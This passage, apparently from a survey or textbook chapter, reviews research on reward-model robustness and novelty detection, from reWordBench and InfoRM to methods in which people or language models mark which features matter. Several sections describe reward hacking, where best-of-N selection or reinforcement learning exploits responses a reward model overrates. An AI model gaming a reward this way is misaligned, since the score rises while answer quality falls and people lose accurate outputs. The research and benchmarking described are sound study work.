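For detection, LeVine and colleagues adapted the energy score from image classifiers:

S = −log(e^{r(x, y₁)} + e^{r(x, y₂)}),

where a high S counts as novel. The results are weak. With a threshold that treats 95% of one group correctly, the detector gets 60% to 72% of the other group wrong. Moreover, when both prompt and summaries are translated, the reward model makes only about eight more errors per 100 pairs than in English. Even a perfect detector of foreign languages would therefore flag many judgments that were still right.

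The energy score also means something different for a reward model. A classifier's raw score for a class rises as an image looks more like the training examples of that class, but a reward model's score rises as the answer gets better. A pair with scores of 3 and 2 has S ≈ −3.3, and a pair with scores of −3 and −4 has S ≈ 2.7, so two bad summaries in ordinary English count as more novel than two good ones. Adding a constant to both scores also changes S, but not the Bradley–Terry probability. The worst case is an answer that the reward model greatly overrates, because its high score makes it look familiar.

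LeVine and colleagues chose the energy score because it needs only the reward model's outputs, which may be all that a user can obtain. This constraint is reasonable, but it gives the detector very little information about what is new.

### Rewording that should not matter

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on a much wider range of changes. It altered RewardBench, a standard collection of response pairs with known preferences, using 28 transformations that should not change which response is better.

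| Kind of transformation | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Ten quotation marks on each side of the text; a random web address at the end; the preferred response pasted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it |
| Natural variation | A machine paraphrase; five rounds of translation into Spanish and back; typing errors in 30% of words |
| Changes for one domain | Shorter variable names in code; misleading comments in code; a different format for the final answer in mathematics |

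Wu and colleagues judge the models mainly by how they rank each pair of answers, not by whether each score stays the same. Putting quotation marks around an answer makes it uglier, so a lower score might be correct, but putting them around both answers should not reverse their ranking.

They tested ten of the best reward models on RewardBench. Seven output scores, and three are language models that choose between two responses. All ten were brittle, and in many cases accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing. The scoring model that did best on the original pairs was no longer the best of the seven under 18 of the 28 transformations. Some transformations hardly affected how the models ranked responses but changed the scores a lot, which could still disrupt reinforcement learning because it uses the score itself as the reward.

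RewardBench's mathematics test shows how such errors can arise. The correct solution always gives its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always gives it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. Before the swap, correctness and format had always agreed, like the robot's two sensors before it encountered lava. The swap introduced only an unfamiliar combination of correctness and format.

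These cases are like the fog on the lawn. The intended ranking has not changed, but the designed reward is wrong, so a novelty detector that tolerated the rewording would accept a mistaken score.

Wu and colleagues therefore try to make the reward model itself more robust. They paraphrase each training response y with another language model to get ỹ, then minimise

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

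where s is the human score and α sets how strongly training penalises a difference between the two versions. Training on paraphrases alone also helped with other transformations, such as added quotation marks.

| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary training: original, altered | With the paraphrase penalty: original, altered | Drop, ordinary | Drop, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 78.3% | 90.5%, 82.6% | 15.3 points | 7.9 points |
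| Chat Hard | 70.6%, 54.1% | 66.4%, 57.7% | 16.6 points | 8.7 points |
| Safety | 84.6%, 75.3% | 78.9%, 73.1% | 9.2 points | 5.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 65.9% | 84.9%, 69.1% | 20.7 points | 15.8 points |

The smaller drops are partly misleading, because the penalty also lowers accuracy on the original pairs. That loss accounts for roughly half of the improvement on Chat Hard and all of it on Safety, where the penalised model is less accurate on the altered pairs too. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model does worse on Safety because their training data contained no explicit safety examples.

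The penalised model was nonetheless more useful for choosing answers. A language model judge preferred its results in up to 59% of comparisons when each reward model picked the best of 64 responses or selected responses for further training. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the same benchmark to compare training methods on reward models built from Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

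The designer decides which changes should not matter, as with the altered images in AugMix. Wu and colleagues checked some paraphrases by hand but could not guarantee that all of them kept the original meaning. If a paraphrase of medical advice drops a warning about dosage, the penalty trains the reward model to give both versions the same score.

### Subtracting prediction error from the reward

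Making a reward model robust to known changes doesn't help with responses that nobody thought to include. These responses are more dangerous when the system selects the highest-scoring candidate than when it picks one at random. If one response in 200 is wrong but scores higher than any correct answer, the chance that at least one such response appears is about 2% among 4 candidates and 92% among 512. Whenever one appears, the system selects it. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score goes up while the quality of the answer goes down.

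Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reduce the score of unusual responses. Their method reverses a technique for exploration in reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for reaching states where a network makes large prediction errors. It has four steps:

1. Take the first 10 layers of the trained reward model and keep them fixed. Their output for a prompt and response is the target, T(x, y).
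2. Collect ordinary responses from the language model and train a smaller network, P, to predict the target from the same text.
3. For a new response, compute the prediction error α(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖². It should be small for responses like those in step 2 and large for others.
4. Choose the response with the highest value of r(x, y) − λα(x, y), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

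They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (a small language model) and an OpenAssistant reward model. They trained P only on responses to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, but also applied it to harder mathematics (MATH-500) and to reasoning problems from other domains (BigBench-Hard). The intended reward was whether the final answer was correct. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

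| Selection by | GSM8K: peak, N = 512 | MATH-500: peak, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard: peak, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. But on the two harder sets, the system did best when it selected the response with the smallest prediction error, without using the reward model's score. Even on GSM8K, adding the score to the penalty gained less than one point at N = 512. These results show that a typical response from this language model is often a better choice than the one its reward model scores highest, but not that the penalty can identify which unusual responses the reward model has scored wrongly.

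The choice of features matters. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's layers with a randomly initialised network, accuracy at N = 512 on GSM8K never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features at the best setting. A more accurate predictor made selection slightly worse. They explain that a very accurate predictor can also reconstruct the features of unusual responses, so those responses no longer stand out.

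Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method for penalising all unusual responses alike, including those that are better than usual. Testing whether their own method avoids this would require answers that are unusual but correct. On GSM8K, one example is a correct solution that omits the marker the prompt asks for before the final number. A wrong solution still looks normal if it includes the marker.

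Yu and colleagues don't report results for these two groups. Of the six responses they print as examples, the three correct ones all have the marker and the three wrong ones all lack it, so format and correctness agree, as they did in the mathematics part of RewardBench. They also note that on easy problems most responses contain the correct answer but not all follow the format, and that the penalty alone filters out the badly formatted ones. This may be useful when the format is required, but the penalty is then responding to presentation, much as image detectors respond to blur and drawing style.

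Their theory also leaves out unusual but good answers. It represents each response as a point in a space of features and assumes that the designed and intended rewards agree on a familiar subspace V. The designed reward can vary along directions outside V, but the theory assumes that the intended reward does not depend on them. Under further conditions, the method's loss becomes negligible relative to the best available reward as N grows.

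For example, let q be the correctness of an answer and g a new feature outside V. If the intended reward is q and the designed reward is q + g, a wrong answer with q = 0 and g = 3 scores higher than a correct one with q = 1 and g = 0. Subtracting |g| puts the correct answer first. But if raters would have valued g, perhaps because it measures how clearly the answer explains an error in the question, the intended reward is also q + g and the penalty removes a real benefit. In inverse reward design, the weight of an unseen feature stays at its prior. The theory here sets that weight to zero, so every new feature is irrelevant to the intended reward, like blue paint, and the only danger is that the reward model gives it a high score.

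### Keeping only what predicts preference

If early features contain too much formatting, one remedy is to measure novelty in a space that leaves formatting out. Miao and colleagues attempt this with InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response before scoring it. Let X be the pair of responses, Y the rater's choice and S the compressed version. Training aims to maximise

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y),

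where I is mutual information. The first term rewards keeping whatever helps predict the choice. The second charges for keeping anything else, at a rate set by β. In practice, an encoder turns each response into a small cloud of points, a decoder scores a point drawn from it, and training adds a cost for clouds that differ from a standard normal distribution.

To detect unusual responses, Miao and colleagues compress a large number of responses from the SFT model and compute their mean μ and covariance Σ. They then measure the Mahalanobis distance of a new response s,

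D(s) = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)],

which counts a deviation as large if ordinary responses rarely vary in that direction. Suppose the space has two independent dimensions, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A response 5 units from the mean along the wide dimension has a distance of 0.5, but along the narrow one it has a distance of 5. If ordinary responses follow a normal distribution, about 88% of them would be at least as far away as the first response, and fewer than one in 100,000 as far as the second. Miao and colleagues flag a response when this share is below 1%. They also subtract a multiple of D(s) from the reward during reinforcement learning, so the language model learns to avoid distant responses.

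Miao and colleagues trained reward models on two Anthropic data sets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, and repeated the experiments with four language models: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In InfoRM's internal space, responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking were consistently far from the SFT responses, while the other responses stayed close to them. This pattern held across 15 data sets. In an ordinary reward model's internal space, outliers were more scattered, and many were not cases of hacking.

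GPT-4 also preferred the answers of Llama2-7B trained with InfoRM's compressed reward to those of the same model trained with an ordinary reward model. InfoRM won 58.5% of comparisons and lost 13.9% on the helpfulness data, and won 63.6% and lost 7.6% on the harmlessness data. Adding the distance penalty helped little with helpfulness (28.2% won and 24.2% lost against InfoRM alone) but more with harmlessness (39.2% and 16.3%), where some hacking had remained. On RewardBench, which InfoRM was not trained on, InfoRM was 1.2 to 3.8 points more accurate than ordinary reward models, depending on the language model. On the data sets used for training, their accuracy was almost the same.

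The evidence about hacking depends heavily on GPT-4's labels. Miao and colleagues prompted it to look for known problems, such as excessive caution, answers that miss the question and needless repetition. It would probably have labeled a new kind of hacking as normal. GPT-4 also judged the comparisons, so a fault it overlooks could affect both sets of results.

The InfoRM experiments also lacked a set of unusual answers that people would consider good. Some indirect evidence suggests that InfoRM tolerates useful changes. The standard alternative to its distance penalty, a KL penalty, keeps the probability of each word or word fragment close to its probability under the SFT model. With Llama2-7B on the helpfulness data, the distance penalty won 57.0% of comparisons against the KL penalty and lost 13.0%. The language model had therefore improved in ways that the KL penalty would have restricted.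 But these answers could differ in wording from the SFT model's and still be ordinary in InfoRM's space. A fairer test would include a correct answer in verse, or a polite rejection of a false premise that no SFT response had questioned.

The familiar cloud also consists of the wrong responses for judging what is new to the raters. Miao and colleagues trained their SFT models on ShareGPT conversations, but the raters had compared answers in the Anthropic data sets. The proof that links the distance penalty to cautious reinforcement learning assumes that the SFT models' responses and the answers the raters compared come from the same distribution. Yu and colleagues make a similar substitution by training their predictor on the language model's own responses. Like the detectors trained on an agent's own runs, both methods therefore measure mainly what is new to the language model rather than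 to the raters.

Compression adds a further risk. As with lava in inverse reward design, training doesn't determine how the encoder will treat a feature that never varied in the comparisons. If a feature varied but didn't affect the raters' choices, the objective pushes the encoder to discard it.

Web links are a plausible example. Suppose raters compared answers containing many different addresses, all safe, so the addresses never affected their choices. The encoder can then compress the answers by representing every link the same way. If the language model later links to a fraudulent site, the compressed response may be the same as with a safe link, with the same high reward and the same small distance. The reward model receives the full address, but its detector uses only the compressed response, which omits it.

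Early features are more likely to preserve the address, so Yu and colleagues' penalty is more likely to respond to the fraudulent site. It might respond just as strongly when a reputable newspaper changes its domain name. The raters would have objected only to the fraud, but neither method could have learned this because the raters' comparisons contained no fraudulent links.

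## Studies in which people say what is relevant

The raters would have objected to a fraudulent link, but nobody asked them about one. An ordinary novelty detector doesn't collect any judgments from its user either. Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, point out that when the data have no labels, a user can define the task only by choosing the features. If a lawn robot records terrain, colour and temperature, its detector will flag an unusual value of any of them, whether or not the owner wants that.

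Users tend to record anything that might be informative, and each irrelevant feature makes ordinary data more likely to look unusual. Suppose 1% of ordinary lawns have an extreme value on any given feature, independently of the others. With 50 features, about 39% of ordinary lawns will have at least one extreme value. But as Emmott and colleagues also note, a user who knew exactly which features distinguish the anomalies could use a simple rule instead of an anomaly detector. The methods below are for users who know part of what matters.

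### Naming what to ignore

It is often easier to say what doesn't matter than to list everything that does. Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022), in *Red PANDA*, therefore ask the user for a single attribute to ignore, such as the camera angle. They start with normal images, each labelled with its value of that attribute, and remove the attribute from the representation in four steps:

1. Divide the images into groups by the attribute, for example one group per camera angle.
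2. Train an encoder to spread the images of each group apart, comparing images only within their own group. If every group fills the space in the same way, an image's position says little about which group it came from.
3. Train a second network to rebuild each image from its position and its attribute label. Because the label is supplied, the encoder can drop the attribute but has to keep everything else.
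4. Score a new image by its distance from the nearest normal image.

To test the method, Cohen and colleagues removed some combinations from the training data, such as one car model at one angle. They call these pseudo-anomalies because only the pairing is new. The table compares Red PANDA with DN2, which uses a similar distance score on features from an ordinary image classifier. All figures are AUROC, and the middle pair should be close to 50%.

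| Data (attribute to ignore) | Anomalies vs all normal images: DN2, Red PANDA | Pseudo-anomalies vs familiar images: DN2, Red PANDA | Anomalies vs pseudo-anomalies: DN2, Red PANDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D (camera angle) | 94.6%, 98.5% | 56.4%, 50.6% | 91.6%, 98.0% |
| SmallNORB (camera angle) | 90.8%, 95.3% | 81.9%, 58.1% | 76.8%, 94.3% |
| Edges2Shoes (photo or sketch) | 50.0%, 78.1% | 63.1%, 71.1% | 45.5%, 71.9% |

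On SmallNORB, a collection of toy objects, DN2 does well except in the middle column, where it usually ranks a familiar toy at a new angle as novel. Red PANDA mostly corrects this. On the shoes, Red PANDA detects anomalies much better than DN2 but is also more likely to flag a harmless new combination.

Cohen and colleagues expect the method to work less well when the groups differ greatly in other ways. This could be dangerous on a lawn. If all the wet ground in training was dirt and all the dry ground was grass, making the two groups fill the space in the same way would push wet dirt and dry grass towards the same positions. A robot whose owner asked it to ignore wetness would then also lose the difference between dirt and grass.

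### Giving the instruction in words

Yun, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection*, replace the labels with text. Their method, LAFT, uses CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space. To describe an attribute, the user lists some of its values, such as "red", "green" and "blue", and the program puts them into captions. It subtracts the captions' features from one another in pairs and finds the main directions of these differences, c₁, …, c_d. If these directions have length 1 and v is an image's feature vector, the two possible instructions are

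guide: v′ = Σₖ ⟨v, cₖ⟩ cₖ and ignore: v′ = v − Σₖ ⟨v, cₖ⟩ cₖ.

For example, if v is (3, 4) and the only colour direction is horizontal, guiding by colour leaves (3, 0) and ignoring colour leaves (0, 4). The method then scores an image by its similarity to the nearest normal images. The construction resembles Long and colleagues' Semantic Difference Space but uses captions instead of class centres. The definition of style is fixed in SEM, whereas this method lets the user treat colour as relevant for one job and irrelevant for the next.

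Yun and colleagues tested LAFT on coloured handwritten digits (Colored MNIST) and on photographs of birds (Waterbirds). The normal training images were red digits from 0 to 4 and waterbirds on water. The table shows results for a user who cares about new digits and new kinds of bird, so the AUROC for new colours and backgrounds should be close to 50%.

| Instruction | New digits | New colours | New kinds of bird | New backgrounds |
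|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 68.0% |
| Guide by digit or bird | 98.5% | 52.7% | 95.3% | 70.6% |
| Ignore colour or background | 97.4% | 60.2% | 84.8% | 52.7% |

Ignoring colour helped nearly as much as guiding by digit, but ignoring the background hardly helped with birds. Yun and colleagues explain that a coloured digit has only two attributes, so removing one leaves the other. A photograph has many more, so even without the background, pose or lighting can make a familiar bird look unusual. Another of their results supports this. Adding training pictures of waterbirds on land, which should teach a detector that the background doesn't matter, raised the plain detector's AUROC only from 82.3% to 83.0%.

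Guiding the detector by bird was much more effective, but didn't stop it from responding to the background. The AUROC for new backgrounds rose slightly, perhaps because the names of waterbirds are also associated with water. A user who names only what to attend to may therefore still get false alarms from things associated with it.

The list of values doesn't have to be complete. The AUROC for digits was 94.5% when the instruction to ignore colour listed only red, and 97.4% when it gave a long list of colours. But the user has to think of the attribute. Yun and colleagues say that LAFT is not meant to find relevant attributes automatically, or to be used by people without any knowledge or preference. An owner who is tired of alarms about painted dirt might reasonably tell her robot to ignore colour, and it could then miss glowing lava for the same reason as SEM.

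### Judging a failure

An owner who can't say in advance what matters may recognise it when something goes wrong. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that has handled only ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when its owner asks for her glass mug. She can't easily tell whether the glass, the mug's position or the coffee table caused the crash.

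In their method, the user first demonstrates what the robot should have done. A program then looks for the smallest change to the scene after which the robot would have acted in nearly the same way. With s′ for the original scene, s^cf for the changed one and Φ for the list of visual concepts in a scene, it minimises

the number of concepts on which Φ(s^cf) and Φ(s′) differ, subject to |a_t^cf − a_t^h| < ε at every step t,

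where a_t^cf is the robot's action in the changed scene and a_t^h is the user's. The result is a *counterfactual demonstration*, such as the robot successfully fetching a ceramic mug from the same place. The user then says whether the material should matter. If not, the program makes copies of her demonstration with other materials and retrains the robot on them.

Twenty people took part in a study at MIT. Each did 12 tasks, for 240 responses in total, across three domains:

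- 2D Navigation, in which an agent moves to a coloured goal;
- Minigrid, in which it picks up a key, opens a door and reaches a goal;
- VIMA, in which a robot arm places one object on another, with 29 possible shapes and 81 colours.

In the baseline condition, participants saw only the failure and identified the concept that caused it. In the other condition, they also saw a counterfactual demonstration. Counterfactuals made the answers significantly more accurate in every domain (p < .001), most of all in VIMA, which had the most concepts to choose from. Peng and colleagues call the design between-subject, but they also write that participants saw the counterfactual after the baseline questions on each task. If the same people answered twice, some of the improvement may come from having a second look.

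Participants also had to judge relevance, which Peng and colleagues varied by changing the goal. The same change of colour was irrelevant for "go to any goal" but relevant for "go to the yellow goal". When the concept was relevant, participants correctly rejected the counterfactual 79% of the time. Their answers differed significantly between the two kinds of goal, so they weren't just judging how strange the change looked. In the other 21% of cases, retraining on their answers would have taught the robot to ignore a relevant concept.

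The experimenters supplied the goals, so the study measures how well people apply a stated intention, whereas a lawn owner would have to work out her own. The method also can't start until someone has noticed a failure. If the failure is entering lava, that may be too late, unless the robot first rehearses its route in a simulator.

### Saying what drove a choice

People can also give reasons while a system is still learning its reward. In an ordinary comparison, a user might choose one mushroom over another without revealing whether she likes its colour, shape or smell. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also ask her to compare individual features and say which ones were important. They then infer that any feature she doesn't mention is irrelevant.

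The program uses this inference to create additional training data. Suppose mushrooms have two features, and the user prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) because of the first feature, which might be the poison content. The program swaps the second feature's values between the two mushrooms and adds the comparison (0, 2) over (10, 1). If there are six features and the user mentions two, the other four can be swapped in 15 combinations, so one answer can produce up to 15 new comparisons.

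In simulations, the method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning, especially when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task in which GPT-4 translated people's written descriptions into lists of relevant features.

A study with 36 people on Prolific, a recruitment website, gave similar results for mushrooms. Twelve participants only compared mushrooms, 12 also compared their features, and 12 did both and wrote descriptions. The last group did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration than the first, or take significantly longer. But the middle group, which had less to do than the last, found the task harder and took longer. With groups this small, the differences may therefore reflect who was in them, so the study is weak evidence that writing descriptions doesn't make the task harder or slower.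 As in the counterfactual study, participants worked from reward functions the researchers gave them.

Assuming that a feature is irrelevant because a person didn't mention it is also risky when the feature has hardly varied. An owner comparing two paths at 20 and 22 degrees will mention the grass but not the temperature. Peng and colleagues swap only the values that appear in the comparison, which they consider more cautious than assuming that the feature never matters. But their reward model is linear, so if swapping 20 and 22 degrees brings the weight on temperature to zero, temperature will have no effect on the reward even at 1,000 degrees.

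*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses people's reasons more directly. People compare two clips of behaviour and attach reason labels to their choice, and the reward model learns to predict both the choice and the labels.

### Letting a language model guess

Giving reasons takes effort, and people may leave out the important ones. A language model could suggest them instead. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces ALGAE, which compares a human demonstration with the path the robot would take under its current reward. GPT-4o receives both paths and proposes one feature that explains the difference, such as distance to lava. It writes code to compute the feature, and inverse reinforcement learning then finds the feature's weight. If the robot's new path is still too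 far from the demonstration, the process repeats.

Comparing the robot's path with the human's demonstration checks the language model's guess, since an irrelevant feature shouldn't bring the two closer together. The table gives the intended reward of the robot's path, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), after the goal or the relevant object has moved.

| Method | Avoid lava: goal moved, object moved | Keep a cup away from a laptop: goal moved, object moved | Keep a cup away from a person: goal moved, object moved |
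|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 0.93 | 0.66, 0.53 |
| Language model proposes features and weights, without a demonstration | 0.83, 0.81 | 0.63, 0.61 | 0.67, 0.53 |
| Reward learned from the full state | 0.60, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.39, 0.44 |
| Random path | 0.62, 0.61 | 0.37, 0.38 | 0.38, 0.38 |

Although this lava task is also called Lavaland, it is easier than the one used for inverse reward design. The lava was already on the training map and the demonstrator went around it, so her path was evidence that lava mattered. The check was also unrealistically good, because the experimenters measured the distance between paths using the features that truly mattered. A real robot wouldn't know these features, and Peng and colleagues say a person's judgment of the behaviour would be the ideal check. They add that ALGAE works only when the language model's assumptions agree with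 what the user wants.

In Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, the language model decides what to leave out. GPT-4o reads an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", with a description of the scene, and marks each of the 19 numbers in the state as relevant or irrelevant. Training then penalises the reward model for responding to the irrelevant ones. If m⁽ʲ⁾ is 1 for a relevant number and 0 for an irrelevant one, the penalty for a state s is

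Σⱼ (1 − m⁽ʲ⁾) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|,

where ℓ is the instruction and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with random noise added to number j. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero would be simpler, but one wrong mark would then remove useful information entirely. With the penalty, the demonstrations can partly overrule a mistaken mark.

If the instruction is only "Stay away", a second language model, GPT-5, compares the demonstration with the shortest path and infers what the person was avoiding. In simulation and on a real robot arm, Masked IRL did up to 15% better than earlier methods that learn from instructions, while using up to 4.7 times less data.

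The simulated users had weights of +1, −1 or 0 on five features, and each instruction described some of those features. Household instructions are less complete. For example, someone who says "Stay away from the laptop" to a robot carrying hot coffee probably also wants it to stay away from her face, but Hwang and colleagues' example of an accurate mask keeps only the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop.

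*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to help a robot decide what to ask. The robot first learns from a person's demonstrations, then divides the features into three groups: relevant features the person controlled well, relevant features she neglected, and irrelevant features. The variance in the demonstrations separates the first two groups, and the language model identifies the third. Each group gets a different prior on its reward weights.

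| Features | Average weight | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Taught well | As learned from the demonstrations | As learned from the demonstrations |
| Neglected | 0 | Unlimited, apart from a cap on the overall size of the weights |
| Irrelevant | 0 | Small, and smaller the surer the language model is |

The robot then shows the person pairs of paths and asks which is better. It chooses the pairs from which it expects to learn most, and these differ mainly in the neglected features. It can also tell the person which features it is uncertain about. In simulation, the new prior improved on standard preference learning by up to 30.8% when the robot asked few questions. In a study with people, the prior and the explanations each made the learned reward significantly more accurate, and they worked best together.

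Inverse reward design had to leave this distinction to its prior. If a language model puts blue paint in the irrelevant group and lava in the neglected one, the robot will ask about lava and drive over the paint. But a mistake by the language model can be hard to correct, because when the robot tells the person to attend only to the neglected features, it assumes that her answers depend on nothing else. The weights of the other features then drop out of the likelihood, as the lava weight did in inverse reward design. If the language model has wrongly classed lava as irrelevant, no answer to these questions will change the robot's estimate of the lava weight.

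### What an answer is worth

Whether the robot should ask at all depends on how much the answer could save. On the two-route lawn, suppose the strip on the short route has a 10% chance of being lava. If the robot doesn't ask, the short route has an expected reward of 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0, so it takes the long route and gets 0.7. If it asks and the owner always answers correctly, it takes the short route 90% of the time and the long one 10% of the time, for an average of

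0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97.

The question therefore saves 0.27 on average, before counting the cost of asking it. For any probability p of lava, the saving is

(1 − 0.3p) − max(1 − 10p, 0.7),

which equals 9.7p up to p = 0.03 and 0.3(1 − p) above it.

| Chance of lava | Without asking, the robot takes | Average saving from asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Short route | 0.01 |
| 1% | Short route | 0.10 |
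| 3% | Either | 0.29 |
| 10% | Long route | 0.27 |
| 50% | Long route | 0.15 |
| 90% | Long route | 0.03 |

A question is most valuable at the 3% threshold, where both routes have the same expected reward. This is much lower than the 50% at which the robot is least certain whether the strip is lava. If interrupting the owner reduces the reward by 0.05, the robot should ask when the chance of lava is between about 0.5% and 83%.

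These figures are for a robot that maximises expected reward. If its sample of possible rewards included lava, a worst-case planner would take the long route even at 0.1%, so asking would save it 0.30. Asking is more valuable for a robot that is cautious about harmless novelty, because the answer is usually that it can continue.

The saving falls quickly if the owner makes mistakes. Suppose she always recognises harmless ground but recognises lava only 79% of the time, a figure taken from the counterfactual study. The robot then drives into lava 2.1% of the time. Whenever it does, it ends up 9.7 worse off than if it had taken the long route, so the saving falls to 0.27 − 0.021 × 9.7 ≈ 0.07. If she recognised lava less than about 72% of the time, the robot would do better to take the long route without asking.

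### What people leave out

An owner who has never thought of lava can't list it as relevant, and people also overlook more ordinary things. Before their main study, Peng and colleagues asked five people to list the concepts relevant to tasks in VIMA without showing them counterfactuals. None did better than chance. Two listed too many concepts because they weren't sure what would affect the robot, and the other three listed too few. For the task of putting an object on a blue pan, these three named the pan's colour but not its shape, because they hadn't considered that the goal could be anything other than a pan.

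Five people are too few to estimate how common such mistakes are, but a reward designer could easily make the second kind. Counterfactuals helped by showing participants how a scene could vary, though the program could vary only the concepts on its list. If the list for a lawn contains colour and terrain but not temperature, no counterfactual will show the owner a hot patch of ground.

Her answer also depends on what the robot draws her attention to. Suppose path A scores 2 points higher than path B for staying away from a laptop and 1 point lower for passing close to a person. In Merker and colleagues' model, someone who weighs both features equally prefers A with probability σ(2 − 1) ≈ 73%. If the robot tells her to attend only to the person, the probability falls to σ(−1) ≈ 27%. Both answers are honest, but a robot that is wrong about which features she considered may conclude that she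 likes it to come close to people.

Even a correct answer about what is relevant in one task may not apply to the next. A mushroom's taste matters to a chef, while a collector may care only about its appearance. The glass mug is a suitable substitute if the owner wants any mug, but not if she thinks of it as a cup. Paint on the lawn is harmless when dry but may not be when wet.

A robot can save a lot by remembering answers. If avoiding a harmless strip loses 0.3 per visit, asking about it once saves 20 × 0.3 = 6 over 20 visits. But the answer "paint is fine" is safe to reuse only under the conditions the owner had in mind, and she may not have mentioned that the paint was dry.
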